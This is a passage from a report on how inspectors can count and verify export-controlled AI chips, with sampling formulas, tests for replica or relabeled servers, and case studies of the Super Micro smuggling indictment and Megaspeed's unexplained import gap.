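One unexplained missing module does not prove diversion, but the inspectors should respond by drawing more serial numbers to check during the same visit, before the company can move anything. If the new sample also contains unexplained gaps, they should count the whole site. If it does not, they should still report the missing module and give the company a deadline to account for it.

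### Rooms the inspectors may not enter

Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep inspectors out of a room. It may contain another customer's equipment or secret work, or a technician may be repairing a high-voltage line there. The inspectors should ask who denied access and get the reason in writing. If the problem is temporary, they can seal the door and return later in the visit.

If a company objects to a count because of secrecy, the inspectors can offer to see less. Chemical weapons inspections have a similar arrangement, called managed access, in which the host may cover sensitive equipment and turn off screens. At a data center, one inspector might enter without a phone, look only at the servers in the sample and let an employee take the photographs. A company would need a very good reason to reject even this, since serial numbers reveal nothing about a customer's data.

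If the room stays closed, the inspectors keep its serial numbers in the sample and record them as unverified. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 chips at the example site are meant to be in that room. About 59 of the 294 sampled chips will then be there, and the inspectors should not replace them with 59 from elsewhere. They can report a result for the other 8,000 chips but not for the whole site.

The electricity meter for the closed room can provide some evidence. If the room supposedly contains 250 busy B200 servers but draws only enough power for 50, most of the servers are probably idle or absent. A high reading is less informative, because other equipment could be using the power.

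The next step depends on the checker's authority. An export control officer can recommend an unverified rating. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence may have to qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one. A chip seller has no such powers unless its contract grants them. BIS and sellers could avoid many of these disputes by making access to every room with controlled chips a condition of the license or sale.

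### Photographs and the signed report

Avellar and Grunewald recommend photographs with the time and location embedded in the file, and screenshots of the matching inventory records. Location data can be unreliable inside a large metal building, and a company that supplies the camera could alter it. Inspectors should use their own camera if they can, and take a continuous series of pictures from the street entrance to the first rack. For each sampled server, they need one picture close enough to read the label and another that shows the server's position in the rack.

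In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the report gives the number and serial numbers of the chips that the inspectors verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further action. It should also list the items and rooms that the inspectors could not check. A reader who sees only "294 chips selected, no chips missing" would not know that 59 of them were behind a locked door.

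Before the inspectors leave, they and the company's representative should sign the list of findings. The representative's signature confirms what the inspectors saw and where, and the company can add its objections. Each side keeps a copy, so neither can easily change the findings later. The inspectors should file the photographs and notes the same day, because many of BIS's files on earlier checks lacked such evidence.

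### Staff time for 300 chips

The estimate below is for a running, air-cooled site with 300 sampled chips, each in a different server. Two inspectors work together except when tracing mismatches. All times are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identities, documents and the floor plan | 2 hours | 4 |
| Finding 300 servers, reading the numbers and taking photographs | 5 minutes each | 50 |
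| Making 60 floor-to-list checks | 4 minutes each | 8 |
| Opening ten servers | 45 minutes each | 15 |
| Tracing ten mismatches | 30 minutes each, one inspector | 5 |
| Writing and signing the report | 4 hours | 8 |
| Total | | 90 |

Two inspectors would need nearly six working days for the count, and four inspectors in two pairs would need about three. These estimates exclude travel and the time of the company's staff, who would have to escort each pair and provide a technician.

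Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the assumed five minutes per server. At three minutes the total drops to 70 hours, and at ten it rises to 140. CNAS estimates up to ten minutes per chip for one person, which gives the same 50 hours for the main task as five minutes for a pair. The inspectors could save time by leaving out the opened servers or working alone, but neither shortcut would be sensible at a site with hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One such count would take the time BIS's officers now spend on roughly seven ordinary checks.

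## Telling genuine servers from replicas and relabeled hardware

Inspectors who rely on labels can follow the procedure correctly and still count a replica server as genuine. US prosecutors allege that smugglers tried to exploit this weakness in the Super Micro case.

### The charges

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment (26 Cr. 100) against three men connected with California-based Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer." The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people who worked for it.

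According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call "Company-1," order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

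Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter in identifying Company-1 as OBON Corp., a little-known firm in Bangkok, and Alibaba as one of several final customers. US authorities had charged neither company when the article appeared in May 2026. Alibaba denies involvement and says it has no business relationship with OBON or Super Micro. Siam AI, a Thai cloud company that OBON helped create, also denies involvement. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

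### How the orders got past Super Micro's compliance team

The compliance team had doubts about Company-1 early on. Sales to the company rose quickly, to nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024, and that October the team began an audit and paused shipments. The team paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, and the $510 million worth of servers followed within weeks.

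Bloomberg found the same pattern in import records. OBON's imports of AI servers fell after the first hold, then rose steeply in April and May 2025, just before a US rule was due to require permits for chip sales to Thailand. Fortune (2026) quotes one message about the chips: "Let us run fast before May 13!"

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang helped Company-1's executives manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

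In August 2025 the compliance team ordered another review. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, in Company-1's warehouses. They also allege that Company-1 paid for off-site entertainment for one of Super Micro's auditors, which would mean the auditor missed at least part of the visit.

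Several days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. That hold was still in place when prosecutors filed the charges.

BIS did its own post-shipment check in December 2025. To prepare for it, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked them in Super Micro's cartons. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of making false statements to the Commerce Department officer who came to inspect.

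It is unclear whether that officer believed the display. The U.S. Department of Justice describes it only as an attempt to pass the inspection, but Super Micro's chief executive wrote that the schemes deceived federal authorities as well as the company's compliance team (Liang, 2026, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*).

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with three counts, none of them for obstruction. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

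Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro and argued that the subpoenaed documents could help the defense. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that Chang had not appeared in court. Constantin's account fits better with the Justice Department's description of Chang in March as a fugitive. Sun has pleaded guilty to the four counts, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved.

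Super Micro is not a defendant, calls itself a victim, and has cut ties with all three men. Its independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate, and Supermicro (2026) announced the results on August 20. The investigators found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties. The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. The board adopted all of the independent directors' recommendations on export compliance.

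These findings could be correct even if every charge in the indictment is true, because the indictment concerns a senior manager who has since left and sales through an intermediary. An earlier board review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and also found no evidence of evasion. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the alleged smuggling was already under way at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also subpoenaed the company, and in July 2026 Taiwanese authorities detained four of its employees for questioning about sales to a technology company.

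### Which controls failed

If the allegations are correct, several different controls failed, and most of the tests that would have helped are simple.

| Step | What prosecutors allege | Control that failed | Test that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the orders | False records showed Company-1 as the user | Customer paperwork | Confirm the site and its power supply with the landlord and the utility |
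| Checking the data center space | Chang helped produce false leases | Review of documents from the customer | Call the landlord on an independently sourced number, then visit |
| Holding shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds | The compliance team's authority | Count the earlier deliveries before releasing any more |
| August 2025 audit | Replicas stood in for servers, and the auditors were not all independent | Physical inspection | Choose two servers at random and turn them on |
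| December 2025 check | Sun and a broker moved labels onto replicas | Serial-number check | Compare the printed numbers with those stored in the hardware |

The leases were probably the easiest deception to expose. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 chips to the case, enough to fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. At an assumed 10 kilowatts each, those servers would need about 100 megawatts. Few buildings in Southeast Asia have that much power, and their owners are easy to find. If OBON is Company-1, the mismatch is even clearer, because the data center it announced in 2024 was a small one in Bangkok.

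The warehouse should also have raised questions, because even a company waiting for its building rarely keeps ordering servers at this rate while the old ones lose value in their boxes. Super Micro could have checked its repair records too. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year in the Illinois study, 80,000 chips in use would need about 360 replacements a year. If Company-1 asked for almost none, its servers were probably either unused or somewhere it could not admit to.

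The holds failed because of a lack of authority, not poor technique. Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer, and The Wire China (2026) calculates that it accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A compliance team that stops such a customer's orders will face pressure from sales staff, and in this case one of the people allegedly applying that pressure sat on the board. Only someone with no stake in the sale should be able to release a hold, and only after a favorable count.

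Random assignment would help with a company's own auditors as well as with outside firms. The company can also withhold the auditors' names from the customer until shortly before the visit, and forbid the auditors to accept hospitality. Sending two people who must both sign the report also helps, as long as neither leaves the other alone with the customer's staff.

An inspection before delivery can establish that a customer has a suitable room for the servers, but not that they will stay there, so it cannot replace a count afterward. For servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, staff from both Nvidia and Super Micro must inspect the site if an order exceeds eight servers, according to prosecutors in Taiwan cited by Focus Taiwan. The prosecutors allege that two people at a Taiwanese company, Flying Tiger Technology, nevertheless got the company onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers and set out to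 resell the servers.

David Rybicki, a defense lawyer at K&L Gates, called the alleged arrangement a "Potemkin warehouse" and a fairly sophisticated scheme that the compliance function had missed (Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). That seems partly right. The inside help and false documents were sophisticated, but anyone who tried to turn on a replica would have found that it did not work. The compliance team also paused shipments twice, so its failure was more in letting them resume than in noticing nothing.

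Nvidia responded to the charges by saying that the enforcement mechanisms are "rigorous and effective" and that it gives no service or support to diverted systems (CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). Refusing support makes smuggled servers less valuable, but it evidently did not deter these buyers. Enforcement did lead to charges, but it is hard to call it effective when a single customer allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers for diversion.

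### Replicas, swapped labels and missing modules

Inspectors need to guard against relabeled chips as well as non-working replicas. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone may take the serial number from a controlled chip and attach it to a different one. The substitute may be a working device, perhaps an older or cheaper model, in which case turning it on will not expose it. A real server can also have empty sockets, or cheaper modules than the purchase record lists.

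The same paper advises inspectors to look for tampered labels and to check physically that equipment works. Those two tests would detect most of what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, but not a working server that carries another server's serial number. To detect that, inspectors have to identify the electronics inside.

### Sample sizes when a test can miss a fake

The sample sizes for missing chips assume that an inspector who draws a missing item always notices. A false item is different because it may pass. Suppose that a share f of the items on display is false and that a test exposes a false item with probability q. Each item the inspectors draw then has a probability of f × q of being both false and exposed. The chance that they test n items and expose none is (1 − fq)^n, so:

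Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − fq)^n

If the test is perfect, q is 1 and this becomes the earlier formula for missing chips. If the inspectors only read labels and the replicas carry the right ones, q is close to zero. If q is exactly zero, the detection probability is zero no matter how many labels they read.

A better test greatly improves detection when most of the items are fake. If every server in a warehouse is a replica and the test catches a replica with probability q = 0.9, testing one server gives a 90 percent chance of detection, and testing two gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99 percent. The inspectors at Company-1's warehouses would therefore have learned more by plugging in two servers than from a complete list of serial numbers.

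The table gives the number of items to test for a 95 percent detection probability:

| Share of items that are false | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 59 | 11 | 6 |
| 10% | 299 | 59 | 32 |
| 1% | 2,995 | 598 | 332 |

When few of the items are false, inspectors need both a strong test and a large sample. If an owner has sold 1 percent of its servers and replaced them with fakes, the inspectors would have to test 332 items even with q at 0.9. This is practical only if each test takes a few minutes, as it can when the servers are already running.

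An imperfect test also increases the number of cartons inspectors need to open. In the warehouse example from the previous section, they opened 59 of 1,250 cartons to detect false servers if 5 percent of the cartons held them. They need to open 66 if opening a carton exposes a false server 90 percent of the time, and 119 if it does so only half the time.

The formula assumes that each false item passes or fails independently. This is often wrong, because replicas from one workshop will look alike and have the same weaknesses. If there is a 10 percent chance that a whole batch is good enough to pass a visual inspection, looking at 50 of the replicas is no better than looking at one, and the detection probability stays at 90 percent. Inspectors can reduce this risk by testing some items in a different way, since a replica that looks right may still weigh too little or fail to start.

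Genuine servers sometimes fail a test too. If 2 percent of them do not start at the first attempt, because of a loose cable or shipping damage, inspectors who try 50 have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that fails. They should therefore treat a failed start as a reason to open the case, because a damaged server still contains boards, memory and accelerators with serial numbers that the maker can confirm.

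### What each test costs and misses

The table ranks the tests from weakest to strongest. The times are for two inspectors and a boxed server. The times and probabilities are assumptions, since there appears to be no published trial of how well inspectors detect false servers.

| Test | Time per server | Chance of exposing a non-working replica | Chance of exposing a working server with another server's label | What it cannot show |
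|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | 1 minute | 0% | 0% | Whether the hardware matches the label |
| Examining the label for tampering | 3 minutes | 20% | 20% | Whether an intact label is on the right machine |
| Weighing | 5 minutes | 50% | 10% | What is in the box |
| Opening the case | 30–45 minutes | 90% | 30% | Whether the parts work |
| Powering on | 1 hour | 99% | 5% | Which server it is |
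| Comparing stored and printed numbers | 10 minutes more | 99% | 90% | Whether someone has altered the stored numbers |
| Attestation | 15 minutes more | Nearly 100% | 99% | Who controls the chip, or where it will be tomorrow |

The last two tests require a running server. They take only minutes in a working data center, but in a warehouse, powering on the server adds an hour.

#### Labels, weight and opened cases

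Inspectors can examine a label closely for lifted edges, old glue, wrinkles, or printing that differs from the maker's. Bringing photographs of genuine labels for the same model helps. Repair staff sometimes replace labels legitimately, so a strange one is a reason for a further test, not an accusation.

Comparing the two inspections of Company-1 may also have revealed evidence of relabeling. Prosecutors allege that some of the replicas from August appeared again in December after Sun and a broker had moved the stickers, so the same replica may have carried two different serial numbers. If Super Micro's auditors had put numbered, tamper-evident seals on a few servers and sent BIS the photographs, the December inspector could have checked whether each seal was still paired with the same serial number. The seals and photographs would cost almost nothing, but companies and BIS would have to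 share their inspection records.

Weighing is most useful for choosing which cartons to open. Inspectors can compare each carton's weight with the maker's listed shipping weight, or with that of a server that has already passed a stronger test. A matching weight shows only that something equally heavy is inside.

Inspectors who open the case can see whether the boards, cables, fans and heat sinks are there and whether all eight accelerator positions have modules. A technician who knows the model should recognize a crude replica in seconds, but cannot tell by looking whether a module works, and two generations of accelerators may look similar under their heat sinks. The inspectors can photograph the serial numbers on any boards they can reach and send them to the manufacturer while still on site.

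#### Powering on

Booting a server fully shows that its electronics work. Inspectors can then run a short calculation on all eight accelerators and watch the server's power use rise.

There may be a quicker version for a boxed server. Inspectors can start only the management controller, which needs far less power than the accelerators. An ordinary wall socket in Thailand or Malaysia, at about 230 volts, should be enough for many models. The inspectors can then connect a laptop and read the server's own serial number without taking the machine to a data center. Because the accelerators stay off, this does not show that they work or are even present, but a replica with no electronics would fail at once. This would probably be the best first test in a warehouse.

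Inspectors can't confirm a server's identity just by checking its label and seeing that it starts, because the owner could have sold a server with eight B200s and put its label on an older working machine. They need to read the identifying information from the hardware itself.

#### Comparing printed and stored numbers

Inspectors check that the serial numbers on the labels match those stored in the device and those in the manufacturer's shipment records. A relabeled server will usually fail this check because the serial numbers stored in its modules, and perhaps the model name, differ from those on the labels. If only one module differs, a repair is the more likely explanation.

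Inspectors can avoid relying on the owner's software by starting the server from their own drive, with software they have checked in advance. They usually can't do this on a server that a customer is using, so they may accept the owner's system for most of the sample and restart a few machines this way.

Stored serial numbers are better evidence than stickers, but not proof. Technicians can rewrite some of them, such as a server's own serial number after replacing its main board. Anyone with the purchase record also knows the numbers, so a device that returns the right one is not necessarily the chip the maker assigned it to.

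#### Attestation

Attestation distinguishes a genuine chip from a replica or relabeled one by having it produce a signature that requires a secret key. The maker builds this key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature.

The inspectors' computer first sends the chip a new random number, so that a recording of an earlier reply will not pass. The chip signs this number, usually together with a report on its built-in software, and returns the result with its certificate. The computer then checks the signature and confirms that the maker issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it. Finally, the inspectors ask the maker which serial number belongs to that certificate and compare it with the label and the list of expected serial numbers.

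A successful reply is very strong evidence that a particular chip exists, works and came from the maker. The reply could still come over a network from a chip elsewhere. For a boxed server, inspectors can easily prevent this by unplugging every network cable and connecting their laptop directly. In a data center, they can instead ask for the server to be switched off briefly and confirm that the replies stop.

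Each attestation reply covers only one chip, so inspectors need eight replies for a server with eight accelerators. Chips that are broken or switched off cannot reply, and older models may not support attestation. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could imitate the chip, though this should be much harder than printing a fake serial-number sticker.

The test also depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates for its chips and keeps the records that link them to serial numbers. Nvidia has little reason to falsify those records, but an independent inspector should not have to tell it which customer is under inspection. Nvidia could give BIS a complete list of certificates and their serial numbers, and inspectors could then ask BIS which serial number belongs to a certificate.

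### A plan for a warehouse and a data center

Inspectors do not need to apply every test to every server. In a warehouse with 1,250 boxed servers, two inspectors could scan all the labels in about 21 hours and weigh 100 randomly chosen cartons in a little over eight hours. They could then open 66 cartons, including any that seem too light, which would take 33 hours at half an hour each. Only the cartons drawn at random count toward the detection probability. They could plug in the management controllers of 20 of the opened servers, and take five to a place with enough power for a full start and attestation.

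If every server were a replica, fully starting five of them would almost certainly reveal it. If half were false, the five starts would have about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. If only 10 percent were false, that chance would drop to 41 percent, so the inspectors would depend on the opened cartons. It makes sense to do the five starts on the first day, because if none of the servers works, there is little point in scanning the other labels.

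Inspectors should use a different order in a running data center, where the strongest tests take little effort. In a sample of 300 servers, they can compare the stored and printed serial numbers of every server and request attestation from every accelerator, unless the customer's software makes attestation impossible. They can then open only the machines whose numbers do not match. Because every accelerator is asked to attest, inspectors also do not have to trust the owner's list of modules.

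An owner may object that turning on a boxed server could affect the warranty. The server's maker can agree in advance to honor the warranty, and BIS could make a power-on test a condition of the export license.

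## Reconciling the count with purchases and imports

A company can pass inspection at every site it shows inspectors and still have diverted thousands of chips that never reached those sites. To detect this, the checker adds up the counts from all the sites and compares the total with the number of chips the company bought. Accountants call this comparison a reconciliation. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has the largest known gap between the two figures, and nobody has yet explained it publicly.

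### Adding up several sites

The checker first has to decide whose chips to count. Large buyers often own hardware through subsidiaries in several countries. Megaspeed received its shipments in Malaysia through a subsidiary called Speedmatrix, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). A search of the parent company's records alone could therefore have missed nearly all of those shipments.

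The checker then collects the serial numbers from every site, with the same cut-off date, and combines them into one list. The other side of the comparison should come from the sellers. Suppose they shipped 20,000 chips to a company and its subsidiaries:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped to the company, from the sellers' records | 20,000 |
| Still in transit at the cut-off | −400 |
| Returned to the maker and not replaced | −100 |
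| Sold to another company | −1,000 |
| **Expected at all sites** | **18,500** |
| Found at two data centers and a warehouse | 18,100 |
| Serial numbers found at two sites | −40 |
| **Different chips found** | **18,060** |
| **Unexplained gap** | **440** |

Totals can understate the loss. If 200 of the 18,060 chips counted belong to a customer that rents space in the same racks, the company has only 17,860 of its own chips and 640 are missing. The checker will notice this only by matching serial numbers. Comparing each chip model separately also helps, because in a combined total, 440 extra old chips could hide the loss of 440 new ones.

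A small random sample at each site is too imprecise to provide these totals, so the checker needs the full list of serial numbers from each site's software. If the sellers can supply serial numbers, it is quicker for the checker to draw a sample from their list and ask the company to produce each sampled chip, wherever it is.

### Reasons for a gap

Most gaps have an innocent explanation, and each explanation predicts something that the checker can look for.

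| Cause | How it creates a gap | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods in transit | The seller has recorded the sale, but the servers have not arrived | The carrier's tracking data and a count on arrival |
| Storage | Inspectors visited only the data centers | A count at the warehouse, with some boxes opened |
| Resale | The company lawfully sold the chips | The contract, the payment, and the chips at the buyer's site |
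| Timing | The purchase total and the count have different dates | Figures with the same cut-off |
| Double counting | Two countries recorded the same chips as imports | Matching serial numbers or shipping documents |
| Diversion | The chips went somewhere the rules do not allow | Serial numbers that turn up there |

Direct proof of diversion is rare because foreign inspectors can seldom search for serial numbers in China, so the checker usually has to rule out other reasons a chip is missing. This is feasible because an owner who claims storage or resale has to name a warehouse or buyer that someone can visit. If the owner cannot say where a chip is by the deadline, the checker should report it as possibly diverted.

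The checker should also compare the count with deliveries, not orders, because the two can differ greatly at the moment. In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt all server shipments while it reviewed approved orders again, which usually takes at least eight weeks, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*. A customer could easily have paid for thousands of chips that are still in a factory in Taiwan.

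#### What customs data can and cannot provide

Journalists and researchers rarely have the sellers' serial numbers, so they use customs data to estimate purchases. Customs codes do not distinguish AI servers from basic laptops (TrendForce, 2025), so analysts have to rely on the importer's description.

The New York Times published an import record for $25.4 million worth of servers that Speedmatrix brought in from California in June 2024. The description includes "H800 80G MODULES*1", which could mean one accelerator per server or one board with eight of them, so a wrong guess would put the chip count off by a factor of eight. The importer's address was a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign, so the record shows that the servers went to Malaysia but not which data center they went to.

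Customs data are even less reliable for chips that are re-exported. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. Anyone smuggling thousands of servers would presumably describe them as something else, so finding no onward shipments in export records is weak evidence that the chips stayed.

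### How many chips Megaspeed imported

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including about 136,000 accelerators. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of that investigation, says the numbers come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half of the accelerators were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

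These figures imply an average of about $34,000 per accelerator, or $270,000 for an eight-chip server. That price is plausible, so the count is probably not wrong by a factor of eight. But counting some chips twice would not change the average. If Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries could have recorded them as imports.

Other totals differ. The New York Times used another data company's records and found nearly $2 billion in imports by Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites a total of more than $4.8 billion over two years.

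The timing is also hard to reconcile. Megaspeed bought about half of the hardware in the summer of 2024 according to the Times's records, but Bloomberg's records have it making most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit rule for Southeast Asia was due to start. If both are right, well over a billion dollars' worth of hardware must have arrived in those six weeks through shipments that the Times did not find. Imports into Indonesia might explain the difference, but neither report establishes this.

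The sellers could settle the total, but Nvidia alone may not know which modules went to Megaspeed, because most of the chips in the Times's records came from Aivres, the California subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), so others must have financed nearly all of its purchases. Its lenders might also have lists of serial numbers, because a lender that accepts servers as collateral has good reason to ask for them.

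Even police can struggle to get sellers' records from another country. Singapore's police and customs service began investigating in February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that Super Micro, whose records the police wanted, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US authorities since July 2025 had produced little.

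### What inspectors found

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia in September 2024. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia hardware was still in boxes. This worried officials because some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere. The same people said US officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

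The boxes alone are weak evidence, because Megaspeed had received about a billion dollars' worth of hardware in three months and few companies could have installed all of it by then. They would have been stronger evidence if the official had recorded the servers' serial numbers and someone had checked a few months later whether the same servers were in the racks. If anyone did this, the results are not public.

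According to the Times, US officials passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Malaysian and Singaporean authorities after the visit. Singapore's government disputes part of this and says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed in June 2025. If Nvidia was warned in 2024 and Bloomberg's dates are right, Megaspeed made most of its purchases after the warning. A reconciliation that autumn would have covered about $1 billion of hardware instead of $4.6 billion.

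#### Nvidia's visits in 2025

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers several times. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman said they had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud." But Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 Blackwells, and Cryptopolitan reported that inventory details Nvidia shared with US officials listed only a few thousand in the data centers.

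An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centers. Outsiders therefore cannot reconcile the count, because they don't know whether Nvidia's staff found all the missing Blackwell chips or only some of them.

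The published figures are also inconsistent. Epoch AI lists 86,000 chips as found and 50,000 as possibly diverted. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, at most 68,000 were older models, so at least 18,000 of the 86,000 would have to be Blackwells, not a few thousand. Perhaps the 86,000 includes some chips in warehouses, or Megaspeed had older chips that were not in the customs data. The gap in the data centers is more than 60,000 for Blackwells alone, larger than the 50,000 for all models together.

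#### Could 60,000 chips have been in storage?

The main innocent explanation, that the servers were in storage, is plausible. Megaspeed was buying quickly before a rule that would have required permits, so it may have bought servers before it had anywhere to put them. Blackwell servers were also difficult to install, and The Information reports that even OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers struggled for much of a year to run them reliably. That difficulty would not explain the boxes of September 2024, because Nvidia was not yet shipping Blackwells in volume, and customers could usually start using the earlier chips within a few weeks.

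Storing so many chips for long would be expensive. At Megaspeed's average import price, 60,000 chips would be worth about $2 billion. Assuming each could earn $2 an hour, Megaspeed would have lost nearly $90 million a month by leaving them in boxes. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report.

A rush of orders before the May 2025 deadline is also consistent with diversion. Imports by OBON, the Thai firm that Bloomberg linked to the Super Micro case, rose steeply in the same weeks.

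Electricity records could help distinguish the two explanations from ordinary use. At about 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 68,000 Blackwells would need about 120 megawatts to run at full power, not counting cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that US officials had already seen a mismatch between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the data center capacity it disclosed. A low electricity bill would show that most of the chips were not running in those data centers, but not whether they were in a warehouse or in China.

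### The investigation in November 2026

In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents made an in-person check with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not give the number of chips bought, found or missing.

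The June 2025 check may have involved little or no counting. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that it took place in Singapore, but the Ministry of Home Affairs says the servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. Agents in Singapore could question managers and read documents, but they would have needed another visit to see those servers.

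Singapore's police are still trying to find out whether the servers went on from Malaysia to another country. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that the former chief executive had committed offenses related to the declarations. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on November 24 that the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

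Malaysia has inspected data centers where Speedmatrix is a tenant, but its trade ministry denies that these visits cleared the company. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ministry is reviewing whether chips left the country improperly. The ministry's own records will help only in part, because Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and has required one to re-export them only since July 2025. Chips that left in May or June of that year would not have needed a Malaysian permit.

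On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, so the listing does not show where the chips are. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

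The public evidence shows fairly clearly that Megaspeed imported far more Blackwells than Nvidia's staff saw in its data centers, but not where the rest went. It seems quite possible that some were diverted, but the evidence would be the same if the rest had all been in a warehouse.

### The sales stop and the later shipment

The American account conflicts with the customs data on one important point. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but according to Cryptopolitan's summary of the Bloomberg report, another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025.

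Deliveries shortly after the June stop would be easy to explain, since some servers would already have been on their way. The Times found that shipments had stopped by late July, and Nvidia confirmed in October that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. A delivery in November needs another explanation.

A server maker or reseller may have supplied the batch from chips it already had. The US statement does not specify whether such companies also had to stop selling to Megaspeed. Or one Megaspeed company may have moved servers across a border to another, and customs recorded the move as an import. The date or description in the customs data could also be wrong.

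Either of the first two explanations seems more likely than a direct sale by Nvidia, but there is no public evidence showing which explanation is right. If the batch was a transfer, some chips are counted twice in the 136,000 and the real gap is smaller. If it was new hardware, Megaspeed was able to get more chips despite the sales stop. Serial numbers would settle the question quickly, because Nvidia could look up when it made each module and which company first bought it.

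### What Megaspeed's census would have to publish

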